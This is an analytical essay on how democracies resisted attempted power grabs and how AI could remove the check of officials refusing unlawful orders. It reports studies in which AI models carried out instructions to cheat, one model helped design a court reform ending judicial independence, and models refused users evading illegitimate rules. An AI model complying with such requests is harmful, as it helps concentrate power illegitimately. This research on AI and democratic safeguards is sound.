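In the United States, the army was only part of the reason Donald Trump failed to overturn his defeat in the November 2020 election. He pressed Justice Department officials to allege irregularities, urged state officials to reopen the count and lobbied Vice President Mike Pence to set the results aside. None of these efforts changed the result, and courts rejected the fraud claims dozens of times. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and interrupted the certification of the result, but Congress resumed it that evening.

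Pion-Berlin and colleagues stress that the armed forces never backed Trump. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had signalled before the election that the president should leave the military out of any such plan. But the researchers also acknowledge that Trump directly asked little of the forces, and that the closest he came to an order was telling the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. The civilian refusals seem more important in this case because Trump had asked state officials and Pence for specific acts that could have changed the result.

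Some scholars dispute whether the US events were a self-coup. The force came from a civilian crowd instead of troops under the president's command, and people still argue about what Trump intended the crowd to do. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that Trump instigated the attack to obstruct another branch of government, which meets their definition. An observer doesn't need to settle the question, because the list of requests and refusals is the same either way.

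The aftermath was very different from South Korea's. Federal prosecutors dropped their case against Trump after he won the 2024 election, and when he returned to office in January 2025, he granted clemency to more than 1,500 people charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. People who join a similar attempt in the future may expect a pardon if their side wins.

South Korea is the hardest case for the finding. Yoon had the support of the defence minister and of commanders whose units went into the Assembly, but much of the force, including colonels and their soldiers, held back, and the attempt failed. The case contradicts the finding if military support is judged by the leaders, but fits it if support is judged by what the colonels and soldiers did. If a researcher who already knows the outcome can choose whichever measure fits, the finding explains very little.

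Timing can also make it hard to tell which check stopped an attempt. In Ecuador in 2005, the military withdrew its support from President Lucio Gutiérrez after Congress had voted to depose him. The military may have decided the outcome, or may have joined the side already winning.

A more modest version of the finding fits all these cases. A leader who wants to close a legislature by force needs at least some military support, but may fail even with it. To apply this finding, an observer has to look below the top command. Loyal generals are a warning sign, but in South Korea much depended on a colonel who controlled flight permissions.

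### Poland, 2015 to 2023

A government that erodes democracy gradually faces different checks, as Poland shows. The Law and Justice party won both the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. Instead of soldiers to enter a building, it needed its own lawmakers to pass bills, the president to sign them and loyal candidates to accept appointments, and it could usually rely on all of them.

The first target was the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had properly elected, and the new majority chose others in their place. The government declined to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings. By the end of 2016 the party's preferred candidate was running the Tribunal, and it could do little to stop the laws that followed.

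But the party could not amend the constitution, because it lacked the large majority that Hungary's government had. It also faced institutions outside its control. In 2018 a law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have forced out more than a third of them. The European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and parliament reinstated the judges.

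The government defended a new chamber that could discipline judges for longer. The EU court imposed a fine of one million euros a day in October 2021, and the European Commission held back recovery money. Parliament abolished the chamber in 2022, although critics thought its replacement was only a partial improvement. Polish judges helped bring these disputes before the EU court by referring cases to it, sometimes at risk to their careers.

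Allies could also check the government. In December 2021 Duda vetoed a media law that threatened American ownership of TVN, a major private broadcaster, after the United States objected strongly.

Polish voters ended the Law and Justice party's government in October 2023. Turnout was about 74 percent, and the party came first but lost its majority. Donald Tusk, the opposition leader, became prime minister in December. The contest was uneven because public television had openly favoured the government, but the opposition still had its own parties and private media, and the count was honest enough.

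Even then, Poland did not return to where it had been in 2015. The party's appointees remained on the Tribunal, Duda could block new laws, and Karol Nawrocki won the presidency in 2025 with Law and Justice's support. Poland's checks took years to work, and they were better at removing the government than at reversing what it had done.

In Poland, few of the important steps required an official to break the law openly, so an observer would have seen few refusals like those in South Korea. It was more useful to watch whether an outside court could still penalize the government and whether voters could still remove it at the next election.

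### What a few cases can support

These six well-known cases differ in many ways at once. South Korea had an opposition majority, widespread live streaming, a recent memory of military rule and a hurried operation, and we can't test what would have happened if one of these had been missing. The opposition majority probably mattered a great deal, since only 18 of about 108 lawmakers from Yoon's party took part in the vote. If the government had held a majority, lawmakers might not have used the same legal power.

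Refusals are also easier to see when an attempt goes ahead. In March 2024 Yoon reportedly told senior officials over dinner that he planned to declare martial law soon. The defence minister, Shin Won-sik, objected. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a school friend who later helped plan martial law. The public learned about Shin's objection only because investigators examined the later attempt.

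Much of the evidence on South Korea also comes from people with reasons to make their own role look better. An officer under investigation after a failed attempt will prefer to describe slowness in following orders as refusal. The three rejected requests for airspace are stronger evidence than anyone's later account of their motives, because other people witnessed the rejections and knew roughly when they happened.

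In hindsight, a source can look more reliable than it was if observers count only its correct warnings. Kim Min-seok, an opposition lawmaker, said publicly in the summer of 2024 that the government was preparing for martial law. The presidential office called this groundless, but he was right. On 5 December he said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would declare martial law again, and Yoon did not.

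### Which checks depended on the leader needing people

Some checks come from people a leader needs, either for their work, as with soldiers and police, or because the law assigns them a task, as with state election officials. Other checks come from people with independent power, such as judges and voters, and do not depend on the leader's needs.

| Case | Check | What happened | Did the leader need these people? |
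|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea 2024 | Soldiers, police and officials | Some stalled or refused | Yes, for their work |
| | Crowd and live coverage | Helped lawmakers to meet | No |
| | Assembly vote | Led soldiers to withdraw | No |
| | Courts | Removed and convicted Yoon | No |
| Peru 1992 | Armed forces | Backed Fujimori | Yes, for their work |
| | Congress | Soldiers shut lawmakers out | No |
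| Peru 2022 | Armed forces and police | Refused to support Castillo | Yes, for their work |
| | Congress | Removed Castillo | No |
| Tunisia 2021 | Armed forces | Backed Saied | Yes, for their work |
| | Parliament | Voted eight months later, without effect | No |
| United States 2020–21 | State officials and vice president | Refused to change the result | Yes, because the law gave them the task |
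| | Courts | Rejected the fraud claims | No |
| | Armed forces | Did not back Trump | Yes, for their work |
| Poland 2015–23 | Constitutional Tribunal | The party's appointees took it over | No |
| | EU court and funding | Forced partial reversals | No |
| | 2023 election | Removed the government | No |

AI most directly threatens the checks that depend on a leader needing people's work. Replacing a police unit with software would not remove a vice president's role in certifying an election, because that would require changing or ignoring the law. But in the sudden cases, the independent checks also relied on people with weapons. South Korea's vote took effect in practice because soldiers left the building, while Tunisia's changed nothing because the army stayed with the president. If a leader no longer needed those soldiers, a legislature could still vote, but it might have nobody to enforce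 the result. Poland was less exposed because the EU could withhold money without the cooperation of Polish police or soldiers.

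## Ask whether officials can still refuse an order

In past sudden power grabs, much depended on whether people fully carried out their orders. People can resist an order only while it requires them to act, they are able to delay it, and they have a reason to. AI could change all three conditions. To judge whether it has done so in a particular government, an observer first needs to know how officials refuse orders today and what makes them more willing to refuse.

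### How officials refuse, and what protects them

An official who refuses an order openly leaves a clear record but takes the greatest personal risk. Raising a legal objection is safer. The official asks for the order in writing or for a lawyer's opinion, and the superior has to give reasons or drop the matter. Delay is safer still because it looks like ordinary slowness, which also makes it the hardest form of refusal for outsiders to detect. Resignation is easy to see, but it lets the leader appoint someone more willing.

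In January 2026 Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who had killed Renée Good. Gotbaum and Sean O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, argue that Mergen could have refused the instruction instead of quitting, but probably did not know it. The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 forbids US agencies to fire, demote or otherwise punish civilian employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Military law goes further and requires service members to refuse illegal orders.

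These protections do not cover an official who merely thinks a policy is wrong. A body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board or a military court has the final say on whether an order was illegal, so an official who refuses must take the risk before knowing how it will rule. Gotbaum and O'Keefe add that the administration has weakened the agencies that hear civilian complaints, and that most federal employees have never heard of the act. In 2025, after a court order barred the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) from Social Security records, many employees kept giving it access because they feared dismissal.

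A legal right to refuse an order is therefore weak evidence that the check still works. Observers in any country learn more by asking whether the body that hears such cases can convene, and whether it has recently ruled for anyone who refused.

None of this law applies to software. An AI system has no job to lose and no right to refuse. If it declines a task, its administrator can change its instructions or replace it.

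### When officials say they would resist

Some of the most detailed figures come from Brazil. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, surveyed federal officials in 2017 under President Michel Temer, who had come to power through a disputed impeachment and whose approval rating had fallen to 3 percent in some polls. They asked the officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could cause society significant harm. About 1,700 officials said how often they would respond in each of these ways:

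| Response | Would do it often or almost always |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38% |
| Quit | 34% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30% |
| Privately disobey | 25% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24% |

Only 7.5 percent said they would rarely or never do any of these things. The true level of resistance is probably lower than these answers suggest, because just 15 percent of the officials contacted responded, those who did were better educated than their colleagues, and it is easier to promise defiance in a questionnaire than to resist at work.

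Officials with a stronger commitment to public service were more willing to object to the policy and to sabotage it, but they were also more willing to quit. Schuster and colleagues therefore conclude that a principled civil service protects against a bad government only for a limited time. If many officials resign and objections then stop, the reason may be that the likely objectors have left, not that the orders have improved.

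In an experiment, Gary Hollibaugh, Matthew Miles and Chad Newswander asked US federal employees whether they would comply with hypothetical requests to implement a policy. They varied who made the request, whether the policy was ethical, how much harm it might do and what punishment might follow a refusal. According to Federal Times (2019), employees were 17 percentage points less likely to say they would comply if they considered the policy the worst solution to a problem than if they considered it the best. They were about 10 points more likely to say they would comply if the request came from a supervisor or a political appointee rather than a coworker, and more likely still if it came from the president.

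The risk of punishment made almost no difference in that experiment, but in Brazil, officials who thought they could easily be dismissed were less willing to sabotage a policy. Schuster and colleagues suggest this is because Brazilians have fewer good jobs to go to outside government. The American result deserves some caution because fewer than 4 percent of the employees contacted took part, and they faced no real risk of punishment when they answered.

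Later studies tested whether support from others affects officials' willingness to refuse. *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, a 2026 experiment with 2,481 Brazilian officials, varied the support available to someone under pressure from a political superior. Support from colleagues, support from professional associations and a credible channel for complaints all increased open resistance. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, 2026) found that a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made US service members more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. If this holds outside the experiment, a divided legislature makes refusal less likely even when no law about refusal has changed.

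Resistance also varies by country and method. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) ran experiments with 942 officials and found Brazilians the most ready to resist illiberal policies, followed by the British and then the Americans. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) studied 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys, using a technique that conceals individual answers to sensitive questions, and found that more were willing to shirk than to sabotage. This differs from the Brazilian survey, where quiet disobedience and sabotage were about equally common, but both studies suggest that much resistance would be invisible from outside.

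Officials also have to recognize a threat before they can resist it. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*, a 2025 study of Israel, points out that in a polarized society officials disagree, as citizens do, about whether the government is endangering democracy. Even conscientious officials may therefore fail to act together.

### Three ways AI could remove the check

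The most obvious way for a government to use AI to prevent refusals is to replace the officials who could refuse. Refusals matter most in a few posts, such as those that release funds, grant access to records or approve arrests, so the government would not have to automate a whole ministry. Partial replacement could also make the remaining officials less likely to resist. The 2026 Brazilian experiment found that support from colleagues makes open resistance more likely, and an official who works mainly alongside software has fewer people to turn to. Nobody seems to have tested this effect directly.

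A government could also use AI to monitor officials who keep their jobs. Rozenshtein describes how DOGE asked federal employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He argues that the same technology could search every email and memo for dissent or disloyalty, and US employees have little legal privacy in their work messages. In the Brazilian survey, closely supervised officials were less willing to sabotage a policy but no less willing to object or resign. So monitoring would probably suppress delay and quiet disobedience first. Open objections might continue for a while, and outsiders might think little had changed.

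The least visible way is to build the leader's preferences into each decision. A model of a president's preferences, which Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy", could check every memo and recommendation. Presidents have had time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and have delegated the rest. A proxy could extend those views to a wetlands permit or a food label, and aides could keep it accurate by checking a sample of its answers with the president.

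The officials would still be there, but they could no longer say they didn't know what the president wanted, and they would find it harder to treat an instruction as an appointee's own idea. In the 2019 experiment, American employees were more willing to comply when the request came from the president. It is unknown whether a prediction of the president's wishes would have the same effect, but officials who depart from it would have to explain themselves more often.

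| Change | Forms of refusal most at risk | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the official | All of them | Whether trained staff could still take the task back |
| AI monitors the official | Delay and quiet disobedience | What the software reads and who receives the results |
| AI applies the leader's preferences | Independent judgment, and delay while awaiting guidance | Whether staff may overrule the system and how often they do |

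### What people and models did with dishonest instructions

This matters more if AI systems carry out improper instructions that people would refuse. The best direct comparison is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025). The study used a standard test of honesty in which a person sees a die roll, reports the number, and earns one cent per point reported, so reporting a higher number than the roll earns more.

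To compare people with machines, the researchers had 390 participants write instructions for someone else to do the reporting. Another 975 people received such instructions and had a financial incentive to follow them. The researchers gave the same kind of instructions to GPT-4 and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They then repeated the comparison with a task in which participants reported earnings subject to a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross.

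Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The people who refused often reported honestly, even though it cost them money.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. In a ministry, somebody would have to foresee each abuse and write a ban for it, and the people who control the software may be the ones who want the abuse.

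The study also found that people giving instructions to a machine cheated more when they did not have to spell the cheating out. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. About 75 percent stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and about half did when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose complete accuracy.

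That finding may matter as much as the models' obedience. Vague orders gave South Korean officers room to stall. But a leader who gives an AI system a goal and lets it choose the means may never have to issue an unlawful order that an official could refuse or a court could examine.

These experiments involved stakes of a few cents, online participants who had not sworn an oath, and models from 2023 and 2024. The results are good evidence that the reasons that make a person hesitate do not stop a model, but weaker evidence about what current models would do if a minister asked for something seriously illegal.

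### Whether current models refuse

Tests from 2026 come closer to answering that question. In March, *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, tested five leading models on 138 scenarios drawn from the history of authoritarian rule, including requests for mass surveillance and disinformation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. In one case, Grok helped design a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernize the courts.

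When the purpose was apparent only from the material surrounding a routine technical task, all five models helped nearly every time, though some occasionally raised a concern. This is a serious weakness, because most government work is divided into routine tasks. A clerk who processes one form may not see the purpose either, but may learn it from colleagues or the news. Hall used other AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judges, so small differences in the scores mean little.

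*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on a much broader range of requests. The models refused 3 percent of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 15 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 24 percent of requests to take power from someone else for the user's benefit. For this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 14 percent when an individual would lose power to 41 percent when a whole society would.

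These low rates are less informative than the variation between models, because a law-abiding assistant would help with many of the requests. Many describe ordinary ambition, such as winning a promotion over a colleague, and none specifies an illegal method. The average refusal rate, including control requests that shifted no power, ranged from about 1 percent for the most compliant model to 35 percent for the least, so a government that can choose its supplier can also, to some extent, choose how often its software will refuse. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the results might differ with it on.

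In an automated ministry, many instructions would come from other AI systems. In PowerBench, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is somewhat reassuring. But *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, a 2026 study of conversations between AI agents, found that agents given a lower status complied more often with requests they should have refused. Some of those requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, but the result is still a reason to test systems in the hierarchy where they will work.

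*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that the models also routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the authority behind the rules is illegitimate. A newsletter article of the same name (Philosophy of Computing, 2026) describes a follow-up in which users wanted to evade measures like those in Hall's scenarios, and the models were again overly deferential to authority, whatever its source. An official who asks an AI assistant how to avoid carrying out an abusive order may therefore get less help than the superior who drafted it.

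None of these tests put a model inside a real government system with an official's credentials and a record of earlier orders. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, a 2026 review of 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, found no test that met all of its criteria for public administration. A ministry that cites a good score on a general test has not shown that its own system would refuse an unlawful order.

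### Developers' rules and government versions

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec are published rules for how the companies' AI models should behave. As Martorell and colleagues summarize them, Anthropic's models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's should not erode civic participation. Taken by themselves, both principles would cover a plan to keep opponents from voting. Quietly replacing a country's senior judges would more clearly fall under Anthropic's, but a model would first have to decide whether the replacement was legitimate, which people in the country often dispute.

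A company can train its models to follow such rules more closely. Anthropic now uses Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate Claude, according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better on them than earlier versions. The improvement is probably real, but scores on scenarios used in training are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in other situations, so Hall wants new scenarios that stay secret.

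The published rules and public tests may also be a poor guide to the version a government uses. Some differences are legitimate, since a defence ministry can lawfully use help that a public chatbot should refuse to give. But a large customer can also press for weaker limits, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Hall notes that his test cannot show what somebody in government or at the developer with special access could get a model to do.

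Developers cannot control who uses some models. Meta released the weights of Llama, so anyone can run it on their own computers, and Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using it. A government that runs its own copy of a model avoids any restrictions enforced through the company's servers, but restrictions trained into the weights remain unless someone removes them. An observer should ask for the rules of the deployed version and find out who can change them.

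A government can also use refusals to protect itself. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The study cannot establish that Chinese regulation caused this, since the models also differ in training data and design. The results still show that a high refusal rate is not reassuring unless one knows which requests the model refuses.

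### Software that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed law-following AI, systems designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. Soldiers and civil servants already have a similar duty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, for example, whether government systems could be built to comply automatically with court orders, and whether military systems should have legal limits that commanders cannot easily override.

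*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents follow European Union law. It gives them harmless-looking requests that could lead them to break the law, and compares each action with the relevant legislation. It also tests whether including the text of the law in an agent's instructions helps. This approach suits rules that the legislation states fairly clearly.

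Many of the orders that matter in a takeover are legally contested. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) divides the actions an executive might take into those that are clearly permitted, clearly forbidden or contested. A compliance system has to either pass each action or flag it for delay, revision or blocking. For contested actions, the result depends on whose reading of the law the system's designers chose.

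Each choice has a drawback. If the AI system follows the executive's lawyers, the leader can get around it with a favourable opinion, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues worry about biased opinions from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If it waits for the courts, it may have no answer when it needs one, or conflicting answers from different judges. If it interprets the law itself, the company that trained it gains great influence over what the law means. Rozenshtein, who counts law-following AI among the possible remedies, says researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

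Soldiers in South Korea faced this problem when they acted on the National Assembly's vote and withdrew before the president had accepted it. An AI system that relied only on the president's office to tell it what the law was would have stayed. People can get such questions wrong too, but not all in the same way, and one officer's doubt can delay an operation while others look for an answer. If every unit uses the same model, it is likely to resolve the question the same way everywhere.

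The most workable version is probably software that refuses only clearly illegal orders, obeys final court orders and passes contested cases to a named official who has the authority to say no. That would preserve some of the old check, but only if the official has enough time and information to do more than approve what the system proposes.

### When a later government inherits the rules

Even well-designed compliance rules can end up helping a government that their writers did not anticipate. To make AI decisions defensible, agencies write down criteria, thresholds and exceptions, and record each decision. Peterson argues that this makes violations easier to catch but also creates a stable boundary (the "alignment surface") between what passes review and what does not. People inside a later government can learn where this boundary is and keep their abuses on the permitted side.

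Peterson models this formally in three stages. First, lawmakers and agencies set the safeguards. Then agencies, under pressure to modernize, adopt AI and decide how widely to use it and how far to standardize its checks. Finally, a new executive inherits the system. With some probability the executive is an autocrat, who weighs the gains from eroding the constitution against the risk that others will detect, contest and reverse the erosion.

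Clearer rules and better records reduce the danger at first because they deter blatant violations. Further reforms that add both auditing and standardization can then increase it, because the remaining danger comes from abuses that comply with the rules on paper. An agency staffed by people is less predictable because its officers interpret the same rule differently. Anyone who wants to turn the agency against political opponents has to persuade many of them, and any of them might reveal the plan.

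The model also implies that a later democratic government may find the system hard to undo because its own work will by then depend on it. Peterson has no data on how often any of this happens, and he does not recommend that governments abandon records or clear rules. His argument is mainly a reason for observers to compare who gets investigated, audited or refused a permit before and after a change of government, because the share of decisions that pass review may stay exactly the same even if the people affected change.

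### Are elected leaders entitled to an obedient administration?

Officials' ability to refuse orders also has a drawback. Voters choose a leader to carry out a program, and nobody elected the officials who obstruct it. Rozenshtein rejects an American version of this argument, which builds on Supreme Court opinions. It holds that the president should control how the executive branch applies the law, because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Software that brought every decision into line with the president's wishes would then be the height of accountability, a conclusion Rozenshtein presents as absurd. Hall's version, which is about companies, is harder to dismiss. If a private developer decides which requests from an elected government its model will refuse, the developer has power that nobody voted to give it.

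The traditional ethic of the civil service supports the objection. Bauer, a scholar of public administration at the European University Institute, argues that the dominant model of neutrality and obedience to superiors gives officials little basis for resisting orders that undermine constitutional democracy. Schuster and colleagues also accept that officials who sabotage a policy and say they are serving the public interest may be putting their own values above those of the voters.

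The objection is persuasive against quiet sabotage of lawful policies. An AI system that makes officials carry out a lawful program faster is not a sign of entrenchment, even if the opposition strongly dislikes it. The objection is much less persuasive against refusing unlawful orders, because the voters who elected the leader did not give that leader the power to break the law, and in most democracies they also elected the legislature that wrote the law. The US protections make roughly the same distinction, covering illegal orders but not disagreements over policy.

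The difficult cases are again those in which the law is disputed. In those cases, open refusal is easier to defend than hidden delay, because a court or legislature can examine it and overrule the official. A government that closes the channels for open objection is therefore more worrying than one that punishes slow work. The same standard can apply to AI. A refusal that the government can see and challenge in court is compatible with democratic control, unlike a developer's secret restriction.

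### Would slow adoption leave the check in place?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the models can do. Governments, for example, tend to adopt software slowly. If they take decades to adopt AI, officials will be able to refuse orders for a long time.

There is some evidence of faster movement. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein said that reported uses of generative AI across the US federal government had grown ninefold in a year. But that count doesn't distinguish a tool that summarizes meetings from one that decides who loses a benefit, and most of the growth may be in tools that don't reduce officials' discretion.

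The argument that AI adoption will be slow is convincing for the administration as a whole, but weaker for any particular office. A leader who wants to get around a few reluctant officials can automate their work first, and may tolerate mistakes that would stop an ordinary project. Monitoring software can also spread faster than software that replaces people, because a ministry can install it without reorganizing its work. Since the average pace of adoption is a poor guide to the risk, an observer should look first at the offices that have recently objected to an order, and check whether they are getting AI sooner than other offices.

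## Count the people a power grab still needs

One official's refusal stops a plan only if nobody else can do the work. To judge how much protection refusals give, an observer needs to know how many people the plan requires and how willing each is to comply. AI could reduce the number of people required without making anyone more willing to comply.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 50 officials, each of whom independently has a 95 percent chance of complying. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If software that carries out every order replaces 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all comply is about 77 percent, even though each is still only 95 percent likely to comply.

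A leader could also reach 77 percent by keeping all 50 posts and filling them with loyalists. But each loyalist would have to comply about 99.5 percent of the time, and the dismissals and appointments would be easier to notice than a software contract.

The calculation holds only if a single refusal ruins the plan. A plan that could survive five refusals would go ahead 96 percent of the time, even if it still involved all 50 officials. An observer should therefore count the people a leader cannot do without, not everyone who takes part. The South Korean colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul mattered because the helicopters needed his permission.

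The assumption that officials decide independently is also unrealistic, because they follow the same news and talk to one another. Suppose that nine times in ten the order looks acceptable and each official complies with probability 0.99. One time in ten it looks doomed or plainly illegal, and the probability falls to 0.59. Each official's average probability of complying is still 0.95, but all 50 now comply 54 percent of the time.

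| Chance that everyone complies, if the average is 95% | 50 participants | 5 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who decide independently | 8% | 77% |
| Officials who react to the same circumstances | 54% | 86% |
| Copies of one AI model that always decide alike | 95% | 95% |

Large numbers therefore protect less than the simple calculation suggests, and extra copies of one model add almost no protection. The copies would differ somewhat, because a model's answers vary with the details of each case. If the model refused, the whole plan could stop at once, but only until the model's administrator changed the instructions.

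Nobody has measured the true probabilities. The 0.95 is an illustration and is probably too high for a flagrantly illegal order. The calculation is still useful for comparing a ministry before and after automation.

### People watch one another

Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* studies coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and explains why people tend to make the same choice as one another. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. The winner is the side people expect to win, even if it has neither the most soldiers nor the most public support.

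Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had lived through several coups, and most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were isolated, and the plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted their own troops would obey.

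Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers seemed ready to support a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. South Korea also supports Orbach's criticism, since civilians helped lawmakers meet, and the lawmakers' vote gave soldiers a reason to leave.

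Most of these were attempts to overthrow a leader. A sitting leader who breaks the law probably starts with an advantage, because officials are used to obeying and expect their colleagues to obey too. A public resignation, a court ruling or a vote in parliament can change that expectation, but software will not respond to these events unless someone has designed it to. Automating half of an agency could weaken resistance by more than half, because the remaining officials also lose colleagues who might have backed them.

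Small groups have seized power without AI. Erica De Bruin's 2020 book on coup prevention, which Davidson and colleagues cite, records that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. They succeeded because much larger forces stood aside. Davidson and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including fear of bloodshed and confusion about what is happening. An observer should therefore consider who could intervene as well as who is needed to carry out a power grab, and ask whether those who could intervene would still be able to if the leader controlled the software they rely on.

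Some groups have more reason to intervene than others. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that "counterbalancing" the army with separate forces, such as militarized police, makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. A separate force has its own interests, and new rulers might disband it. But coup attempts became more likely in the year after a government created a new force, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

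These forces usually exist to protect the leader, so a presidential guard is no safeguard against a self-coup. De Bruin's explanation still helps in judging other organizations. Ten organizations that would each lose from a takeover are probably a better safeguard than a thousand people in one organization that would gain from it.

### What facial recognition did in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of how AI affects the effort needed to control a population. It studies the facial-recognition systems that Chinese police and other local security agencies buy, combining almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

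Agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (the level of government below a province), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes AI's effect on later unrest hard to measure, because places with more unrest would have more AI whether or not it reduced unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got around the problem by using the weather. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for conditions that made local unrest more likely when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder was among the best predictors. The researchers then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where security agencies already had more AI.

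An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security agencies, which suggests that the security systems themselves were responsible for the reduction.

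Police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. They needed fewer people on the street but more to interpret what the software found. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for repression, but also that it had not removed the need for them.

The estimates have several weaknesses:

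- Weather varies by chance but police purchases do not, so something else about the heavy buyers could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues tested past unrest and local politicians' career incentives and found that neither did.
- Two of the four versions of the main estimate for AI alone narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The version with all the controls met it.
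- The results describe how AI dampened unrest in conditions that favoured it, not how much unrest there was overall. In average weather, a larger stock of AI and cameras went with more unrest, probably because police buy where they expect trouble.
- The count of unrest comes from news reports, which censors could have thinned. The results were similar, however, for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

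Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They studied a state where the police already obeyed the ruling party and courts had little power to stop them. Police in democracies use facial recognition too, but its effect on unrest may be smaller where judges can limit how police use the results. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across both kinds of regime.

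### Surveillance since then

Later work describes a wider range of uses but mostly does not measure their effects. Chinese platforms once relied on employees to read and delete posts. That became impossible with more than a billion internet users by 2023, and WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to AI that can block text, pictures and video in real time (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In Russia, a project called Oculus uses automated text detection to filter online content and monitor people who share restricted material, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). According to the same study, widely available language models now have many of the abilities such systems use, including sorting texts, mapping social networks and writing code.

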